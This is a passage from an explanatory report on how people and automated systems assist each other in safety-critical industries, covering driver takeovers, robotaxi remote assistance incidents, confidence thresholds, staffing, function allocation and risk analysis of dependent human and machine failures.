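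There is better evidence for early warnings than for attention checks, at least for limits the car can predict, such as the end of a mapped motorway. Early warnings don't help when the car fails to detect an object. Automation can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. A car might steer against the pull of a soft tyre until it can't correct any further, leaving the driver to take over when the car is already hard to control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor unusual changes and to fail obviously.

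In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's idea to standard remedies such as training, procedures and better design, which can also make a problem worse. For example, an attention alarm that sounds too often becomes one more thing for the driver to manage.

### Reaching a safe state without help

The most dependable remedy is to design a machine that doesn't need a person to take over quickly. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. If a process can fail within seconds, the response must be automatic. She argued that nobody should build such a process if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

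A UN regulation for automated lane keeping applies a similar idea to level 3 cars. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car brakes to a stop by itself, normally starting no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in those 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s². The car must therefore be able to drive safely for more than 500 metres after the request. Stopping in a motorway lane also creates a hazard for the traffic behind.

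Stopping is an easier option for trains because the signalling system can keep other trains away. This helps explain why some metros run without staff on board, although stopping in a tunnel during a fire would still be dangerous. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its automation has to either land it or keep it stable until the crew understands the problem.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

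Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to reject the output, intervene, or bring the system to a stop in a safe state. Oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

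In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, aircraft, trains or marine equipment, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the separate laws for those industries.

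A company could formally satisfy much of Article 14 with a manual, a warning and a stop button. Participants in Volvo's study had instructions, reminders and working controls, but more than a quarter still hit the object. A convincing test of oversight would have ordinary users supervise the system for long, uneventful periods, then introduce an unexpected failure and measure how many recognised it and recovered safely.

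## Answering a machine's requests for help

A takeover requires someone on board who can drive. Driverless taxis and trucks have no such person, so their software sends questions to people elsewhere. In remote assistance, a person guides a machine from a distance while it otherwise drives, sails or works by itself. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a network link. If the video freezes, a remote driver can't avoid a pedestrian, but a car that only receives advice can still brake.

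### Advice and remote driving

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026) replied that its staff can't steer, brake or accelerate its driverless trucks. Tesla's staff can drive a car, but only as a last resort. The table combines the companies' letters with figures from *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

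| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres or approve the vehicle's proposals | Usually 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, or drive it at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from the Philippines |
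| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car, at 2 mph, onto the shoulder of a fast road. The company says nobody has used the tool outside training.

The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels 4 metres in that time at 30 mph, but only 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. There is no comparable threshold for giving a car advice, and an extra tenth of a second matters little when a person needs several seconds to look at the scene and answer. The longer delay is therefore a weak reason to criticise Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, though it is one of the reasons the office gives. The office's complaint about secrecy is stronger, since all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

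### From doubt to an answer

A typical request might begin when a van blocks a driverless taxi's lane and the software can't determine whether the van is parked or waiting in traffic. The taxi stops at a safe distance and sends its camera images and a question to a remote agent. The agent says the van is parked and suggests a path around it. The software checks the path against the latest sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. The company can also keep the answer as training data.

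Waymo says its agents answer within seconds on average, and its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an answer arrives. In one of its examples, a car delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to cross its path. If nobody answers, the vehicle has to stay safe without help. Aurora's trucks are meant to carry out a safe manoeuvre in that case, such as leaving the freeway.

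Checking an answer is harder when the software has requested help with something it can't judge itself. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

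All seven companies later told the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The car's sensors could confirm that its path was clear, but this didn't show whether it was allowed to go. The agent was in Michigan, so the mistake can't be blamed on overseas staff. The mistake happened a month after Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles because of similar incidents.

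For questions like this, a company could have two agents answer separately and let the car move only if they agree. As with inspectors who label the same part, this helps less if both agents see the same blurred image. Waymo evaluates its agents on correctness and handling time, which could encourage them to hurry unless mistakes count for much more than speed.

### Deciding when to ask

The simplest rule is a confidence threshold: the software asks when the probability *p* that its own choice is right falls below a set value. If *q* is the probability that the person's answer is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong choice and *c* the cost of asking, then asking is worthwhile when

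p < 1 − q − c/L

If an error counts as a loss of 100, asking a person counts as a loss of 1, and the person is wrong 1% of the time, the software should ask whenever its confidence is below 98%. If a long queue raises the loss from asking to 20, the threshold falls to 79%. As with automatic interventions, the software's stated probabilities have to match how often it is right. A threshold also misses errors the software makes with high confidence, as active learning does.

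A machine can instead use reinforcement learning to learn when to ask for help. It receives a small penalty for each question and a large one for each mistake, so it learns which situations justify a question. It may also learn that people answer some kinds of question badly. However, if engineers set the penalty for questions with quiet days in mind, it can be far too low when hundreds of vehicles need help at once.

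Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past cases. Engineers collect *n* calibration cases with known right answers and give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the error rate they accept and the brackets mean rounding up. In a new case, the software scores every option in the same way and keeps those that score no higher than this value. If exactly one option remains, the machine acts on it. Otherwise, it asks.

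With 99 calibration cases and an accepted error rate of 10%, the engineers use the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%:

| Option at a dark traffic light | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Cross as at a four-way stop | 90% | 62% |
| Wait | 8% | 33% |
| Turn round | 2% | 5% |
| **Result** | One option left, so the car crosses | Two options left, so the car asks |

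The set of remaining options will include the right one in at least 90% of cases on average, but the car may be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts alone. If it acts alone in 80% of cases and all the errors occur there, it could be wrong in up to 12.5% of them. A car would need a much lower error rate, which takes more data. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, engineers need at least 999 calibration cases.

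The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Engineers might calibrate a car on ordinary days, when a dark traffic light usually means a single broken signal. In a power cut, whole districts go dark and other drivers behave differently, so the car may make more mistakes than the guarantee allows, or request help far more often than the company planned for.

### Staffing for the average and for the worst hour

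Suppose 100 vehicles each send two requests an hour, and each request takes an agent 90 seconds. Those 200 requests create five hours of work every hour. Five agents would have no slack, so a company might plan for agents to be busy 70% of the time. Dividing 5 by 0.7 gives 7.1, so the company would need eight agents on duty.

If requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length around that average, a standard queueing formula predicts that about 17% of them have to wait, and that the average wait over all requests is 5 seconds. But if all 100 vehicles ask at the same moment, and each request takes exactly 90 seconds, the last one gets its answer after 19.5 minutes. An estimate based on average workload misses this delay because it assumes that the vehicles' difficulties are unrelated.

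Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Under the assumptions in the example, they could handle nearly 2,000 requests an hour, about two for every three vehicles. Actual capacity may be higher, since Waymo says most interactions last seconds, but some of these agents also deal with collisions and the police. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, for example, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB.

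### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. The cars treat dark lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a request to a human agent to confirm that they may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller.

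The first traffic lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that the cars' requests for help rose far above normal about 5 pm. Cars then waited at junctions for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The city's transportation authority refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis (SFCTA, 2026), but it seems to have counted stops as vehicles. According to Waymo, some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

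These numbers understate the event's effect on the emergency services. SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times and at least three vehicles got in the way of emergency crews. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The emergency department made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that, from July 2026, a state law requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

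Stopping to wait for an answer may be safe for one car at a quiet junction, but it can be dangerous when many cars do it on the same streets. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff may then need to move certain cars first, which is hard if they handle each request separately.

Waymo can now mark a whole region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. An alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Marking a region is better than relying only on more staff, because one decision can replace hundreds of nearly identical answers. But a wrong decision would also affect hundreds of cars, so it deserves more checking than a single reply. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and can reduce the number of available taxis, which limits the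 queue even if the cause is unexpected.

### Ships and trains

The number of vehicles per operator is less of a concern in shipping so far. Few commercial ships sail without a crew or under remote control, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), the code took effect as a voluntary code on 1 July and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* gives 1 January 2032 as the expected date for a mandatory version.

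The IMO's code for autonomous ships provides for remote operations centres on land. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* says that the master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when not on board. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026), remote crew must be able to interpret the system's output, verify its decisions and override it if necessary. By contrast, people who assist most robotaxis remotely can't take over the controls, and the car may reject their advice.

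A remote master therefore can't rely only on the ship's requests for help. Someone has to be watching to override a bad decision to which the software assigns high confidence, and that person will have the same problems staying alert as supervisors on board. National authorities may apply the existing international standards for training and watchkeeping to staff at these centres, but the wording reported by Infomarine doesn't require them to.

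Ships often have more time than cars to wait for an answer, but they can't pull over. At 12 knots, a ship covers 370 metres a minute, and one that stops its engines in a narrow channel can drift aground or block other traffic. *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that a February draft of the code requires fallback operations for foreseeable failures. It also says that most autonomous navigation systems can't yet interpret sound signals or radio calls from other ships. A person on land could help with these if the link to the ship works.

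On metros without staff on board, controllers typically supervise trains from a control centre. If a door fault stops a train, they can check the alarms and camera images, talk to passengers, and reset the equipment or send someone. The signalling system still blocks conflicting movements, so it can catch many wrong commands, but this check is weaker if the system can't locate the train. A slow answer also quickly delays the trains behind, because they can't pass the stopped one.

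### Gaze and brain signals

A person can also help a machine without stopping to answer a question. In the experiment with the eye-tracking headset, gaze data raised the robot's accuracy in identifying the right object from 26% to 65%. A worker might ask for "the wrench" when there are three on the bench. Based on the request and the task, the software assigns the wrenches probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. If people look at the object they mean 80% of the time and at each of the others 10% of the time, a look at the second wrench raises its probability from 35% to 81%, so the robot may no longer need to ask.

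At 65% accuracy, the robot still chooses the wrong object about one time in three. People also look at things they don't want, such as an obstacle near their hand. If a wrong choice could cause harm, the robot should point to the object and wait for the worker to confirm it.

Brain signals can show that a worker has sensed danger before they shout or reach for a stop button. A classifier looks for these signals in data from scalp electrodes, and the robot slows down when they appear. In related work, *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* lists a hidden semi-Markov model that predicts how manufacturing operators perceive risk.

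As with drowsiness warnings, most of these signals could be false alarms. A system that checks once a second and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would react wrongly 288 times in an eight-hour shift. If the robot slowed down for two seconds each time, this would affect about ten minutes of work. If each alarm caused a full stop and a 30-second restart, the interruptions would take up nearly two and a half hours. Brain signals are therefore better suited to slowing a robot than to stopping it. The distance sensors still have to work independently, since the worker may not notice the danger.

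## Choosing who assists whom in each industry

Designers have long had to decide which tasks to give to people and which to machines, a problem called function allocation. The best-known approach comes from a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. The report lists what people did better than the machines of the time and what the machines did better than people.

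### Fitts's list

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce its 11 statements. In short form, they are:

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force precisely |
| Recognising patterns | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
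| Remembering a lot for a long time | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Taken literally, following Fitts's list means giving each task to the person or machine that does it better. Parts of the list are out of date, since software now recognises patterns in images and stores far more than anyone can remember. Fitts and his colleagues expected this and warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do.

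Critics object that the list ignores tasks that both do well or both do badly, and that it doesn't let the division of work change during operation. They also point out that automating one task changes the others. When software takes over steering, the driver has to supervise it, a new task that people struggle to do well for long periods. Dekker and Woods (2002) therefore reject such lists altogether in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They think designers should concentrate on how people and machines can work together. Hollnagel and Dekker add that comparing people with machines encouraged engineers to make people perform more like machines.

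De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list because it is simple and matches how industries usually automate, with machines collecting data and handling routine control while operators diagnose and plan. They argue that an engineer can't use theories of cooperation to decide whether to automate a particular task. The 1951 report anticipated some of the criticism. It urged caution about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when the machines failed, and it warned that pilots who relied on an autopilot might lose their skills. Fitts later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

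A computer can brake faster than a driver, which is a good reason to automate emergency braking. But comparing their speed doesn't show whether drivers will pay less attention once their cars can brake automatically.

### Six questions about a task

*Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a review that describes function allocation as exploring alternatives and their trade-offs. Designers can do this by choosing a specific event and answering six questions about it:

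| Question | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| How much time is there? | A hand moves towards a robot arm | The machine has to slow down or stop by itself |
| Who has the information? | A ship's officer has agreed a manoeuvre by radio | The officer should decide, or enter the agreement into the system |
| Can the machine detect that it may be wrong? | A scanner's confidence falls when an image is blurred | The scanner can send blurred images to an inspector |
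| Are the errors independent? | Fog affects both a camera and the driver's eyes | Radar may add more safety than a second observer |
| What does human input cost? | A fleet sends hundreds of questions at once | The vehicles need a safe response that doesn't depend on an answer |
| Can someone undo the action? | A dispatcher sends the wrong train first | The software can have more freedom, because the error mostly causes delay |

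If a person can't respond in time, people can only help beforehand, for example by labelling data or demonstrating the task.

During work, a machine can also take human effort into account when choosing who takes control. *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* describes a robot that chose among a human operator, a pre-programmed controller and a policy it was still learning. It based the choice on each one's estimated chance of success and the time people would spend on demonstrations or on recovering from failures. In two simulated tasks and a real navigation task, this approach required less total human effort than other methods.

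If people can undo an action, the machine can act first and let them correct it. Stopping a robot delays work by a few seconds, so a sensor can trigger a stop without anyone's approval. Releasing toxic gas from a tank is irreversible, so an operator should approve it unless waiting would be more dangerous. When there is no time to get approval and no way to undo a mistake, designers should look for a cautious automatic response or remove the hazard.

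### When both miss the same hazard

If either the person or the machine can prevent an accident, the share of hazards that get past both is

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(person misses | machine misses)

Suppose a machine misses 1% of hazards and a person working alone misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the person also misses 10% of the hazards that the machine misses, so together they miss 0.1%. But if the person catches only 20% of what the machine misses, together they miss 0.8%, or 800 out of 100,000 hazards instead of 100.

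Designers have to test the person and the machine on the same hazards, because testing them separately can't reveal this difference. Someone who misses 80% of the hazards the machine misses and about 9.3% of the others still misses 10% overall.

Errors can overlap even if neither partner influences the other. Suppose 10% of hazards occur in fog, where the machine misses 5.5% of them and the person misses 55%. In clear weather, they miss 0.5% and 5%. Their overall miss rates are still 1% and 10%, but both miss the same hazard about 0.33% of the time, more than three times the 0.1% expected if their errors were independent. Automation bias can increase this overlap.

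A person who can overrule the machine may also reject correct actions. If the machine fails in 1% of cases, a person who catches only 20% of those failures would lower the failure rate by 0.2 percentage points. If the same person wrongly overruled 1% of the machine's correct actions, they would add nearly 1 point, so the pair would do worse than the machine alone.

### Experiments with people and AI

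Experiments suggest that this is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points worse.

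| Combination compared with | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 |
| Better of person or AI alone | −0.23 |
| Better one, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Better one, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Better one, when that was the person | +0.46 |
| Better one, when that was the AI | −0.54 |

Participants chose from a fixed set of options in decision tasks and produced something open-ended, such as text, in creation tasks. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

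In two tasks from one of the experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone only when people were more accurate than the AI. The AI was 73% accurate in both tasks. People were 55% accurate at detecting fake hotel reviews, and the combination reached 69%, less than the AI alone. At classifying birds, people were 81% accurate and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That judgment matters because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

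Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People and AI together did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the agreement with the earlier result is fairly convincing, since the two sets of studies hardly overlap.

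The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance, too few for a clear result. The 2026 finding is exploratory, so something else about the experiments behind it may explain the better results.

In TechTarget's *Humans and AI*, Vaccaro suggests a division of work like the one proposed for factory inspection, in which the AI passes uncertain cases to a person. Suppose the AI is right on 99% of 900 easy images and 70% of 100 hard ones, while a person is right on 95% of the easy images and 90% of the hard ones.

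| Who decides | Errors in 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 55 |
| AI alone | 39 |
| AI decides easy images, person decides hard ones | 19 |
| Person decides 100 images chosen at random, AI decides the rest | About 41 |

This division of work succeeds only if the AI's confidence distinguishes easy images from hard ones. If it doesn't, the person's help makes the result slightly worse.

These averages combine many different tasks and measures, so they don't settle what to do in an emergency. Accuracy also counts every error equally, however serious it is. Suppose an AI working alone makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and one of those errors causes an explosion, while a person and the AI together make 20 harmless errors. The pair is less accurate but clearly safer. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue for keeping people involved when they can prevent rare but very serious errors.

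Comparing the pair with the AI alone is also less relevant when the law or safety rules forbid the AI to work alone. A company that must keep a pilot in the cockpit needs to know whether the AI helps the pilot. *AutoAnalysis* excludes rule-based aids and simple classifiers, so its results don't apply directly to many alarm filters and protection systems.

### Six industries compared

The response times in the table are rough estimates for typical events.

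| Industry | How machines usually help people | How people usually help machines | Time to respond | Data | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Monitor distances, find defects, carry loads | Label images, demonstrate tasks, correct robots | Less than a second near a robot, longer for inspection | Many images of good parts, few of rare defects | Products and workplaces change |
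| Automotive | Brake, steer, monitor the driver | Supply driving data, take over, give remote advice | Usually seconds | Plenty of ordinary driving, few crashes | Drivers may be slow to understand a failure |
| Aviation | Fly routine phases, warn of collisions, suggest routes | Supervise automation, handle unusual situations | Seconds in a conflict, minutes for many other decisions | Detailed flight data, few accidents | Crews get little practice with rare failures |
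| Maritime | Project courses, warn of collisions | Supervise remotely, interpret radio calls | Often minutes, less in narrow channels | Vessel tracks, but few records of near misses | Software lacks some of the crew's information |
| Nuclear | Diagnose faults, find procedures, shut down the reactor | Check diagnoses, manage faults outside the procedures | Seconds for automatic protection, minutes or longer for diagnosis | Plant logs and simulator runs, very few serious accidents | Rare combinations of faults are hard to test |
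| Rail | Limit speed, brake, advise dispatchers | Check signalling software, deal with faults | Seconds to start braking, minutes to deal with a stopped train | Detailed operating logs, few dangerous failures | Protection depends on equipment along the line |

Most of these industries have plenty of data on normal operation and little on accidents. In manufacturing, engineers can deliberately produce some defects and ask inspectors to label them. A nuclear company can't cause a real accident to collect data, so it has to rely more on simulators, physical models and crews' knowledge.

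Data on normal operation can still be useful. A railway can use its logs to train software that advises dispatchers, since bad advice usually only causes delays. Software that might weaken the interlocking needs much stronger evidence, so the same company may rely on machine learning for one task and on mathematical proof for another.

Who assists whom also affects which standards apply. According to *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries*, UL 4600 covers the safety of fully autonomous vehicles, while systems that need human supervision should also follow ergonomic design standards such as ISO 9241-210. For railways, EN 50716 covers the development of software that affects safety, including formal methods and the integration of machine learning.

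### Seconds in a car, minutes in a plant

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h when a stationary vehicle becomes visible 100 metres ahead. It will reach the vehicle in 2.8 seconds, about as long as an average driver needs to start taking over. Braking at 8 m/s² takes 82 metres, which leaves half a second to react, so the car has to brake by itself. People can help beforehand by labelling images of stationary vehicles, and afterwards by checking whether the car braked correctly.

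In a chemical plant, a reactor might heat up by 1 °C a minute and shut down automatically at 20 °C above normal. If an alarm sounds at 5 °C, the operator has 15 minutes. The table shows how diagnostic software could help:

| Step | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 min | 1 min |
| Find the cause | 5 min | 2 min |
| Find the procedure | 2 min | 2 min |
| Carry it out | 4 min | 4 min |
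| **Total** | **12 min** | **9 min** |

The operator has enough time with or without the software. But if the alarm sounds only at 10 °C, the operator has just 10 minutes and needs the software's help to finish. An earlier alarm would give the operator more extra time than the software does, but might also cause more false alarms.

The operator can use spare minutes to read a second instrument or ask a colleague to inspect a valve. These checks add information the software may lack and make the operator's judgement more independent. However, extra time doesn't guarantee a better decision, as the hardest scenario in the formaldehyde experiment showed.

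*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends displays that let people recognise problems at the pace of their work. For the reactor, a graph of rising temperature would show trouble earlier than an alarm that appears only at a fixed limit. Practitioners' feedback shaped the recommendations. This suggests that designers can use them, but doesn't show that the resulting systems are safer.

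The time available to respond varies within an industry. A car that detects the end of its mapped motorway 2 kilometres ahead has 55 seconds to hand over control. A ruptured pipe may leave a plant with only seconds, so an automatic system has to close the valves. Designers should therefore decide who assists whom separately for each kind of event.

### Linked safeguards in a risk analysis

Engineers in process plants often use layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards. In *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, Wen (2023) applied it to a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if its pressure rises too high. Wen describes the plant's automatic systems as AI, though most are conventional control systems.

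| Safeguard | Assumed probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Process control system | 1% |
| Operator's response to an alarm | 10% |
| Automatic safety system | 1% |
| Manual shutdown | 1% |

Multiplying these gives an accident probability of 1 in 10 million. Wen's Bayesian network for the same vessel gave about 76 to 1,100 in 10 million. The two methods used different failure data. For instance, the network used an assumed sensor failure probability of 10.5–21.5%. The gap therefore doesn't show the effect of dependence alone.

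Wen's 1% figure for manual shutdown is still far too optimistic, because it is typical of a trained person who isn't under stress. By the time anyone needs to shut down the plant by hand, both automatic systems have failed and the operator's response to the alarm hasn't worked. If the operator has a 50% chance of failing at that point, the accident probability rises to 50 in 10 million, with the other numbers unchanged.

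The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) has five levels of dependence between successive human actions. In its equations, *N* is the probability that the second action fails if it is independent of the first. The table applies these equations to the earlier example, where *N* is 10% and the machine misses 1% of hazards.

| Dependence | Equation | Person misses what the machine missed | Both miss |
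|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 10% | 0.10% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 0.15% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 23% | 0.23% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 0.55% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1.00% |

Under the THERP dependency equations, the person who missed 80% of the hazards the machine missed would fall between high and complete dependence. But the equations describe two human actions, so they give only a rough estimate for a machine and a person. Yang and Park are revising the equations with experimental results in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

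Under guidance from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, analysts first identify why one human failure could make another more likely. If the failures are partly dependent, analysts can estimate the dependence quickly or study it in more detail. They examine how the first failure changes the conditions for the second, for example by leaving less time or misleading the crew about the problem. The same approach makes sense when the first failure is a machine's.

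A risk analysis should also separate failures that the machine flags from silent ones. Suppose the machine fails in 1% of cases, half of them silently, and the person catches 90% of flagged failures but only 20% of silent ones. The pair then fails in 0.45% of cases. If better self-checks flagged half of the silent failures, the pair's failure rate would drop to about 0.28%, although the machine would fail just as often.

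A Bayesian network can represent these connections. Fog, a faulty sensor or a power cut can affect the machine and the person together, while the machine's warning and the remaining time affect the person's chance of success. Analysts should also include harmful overrides, and give a range of probabilities where data are scarce. They should count a separate protection system as independent only to the extent that it doesn't share sensors, power or software with the machine.

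The hardest number to estimate is how often people catch the machine's failures. Engineers can measure this by staging unannounced failures in a simulator. If operators catch 20 of 100 independent failures, the estimate is 20%, give or take about 8 percentage points. Even this rough figure is a much better basis for a risk analysis than the operators' success rate when they work alone.
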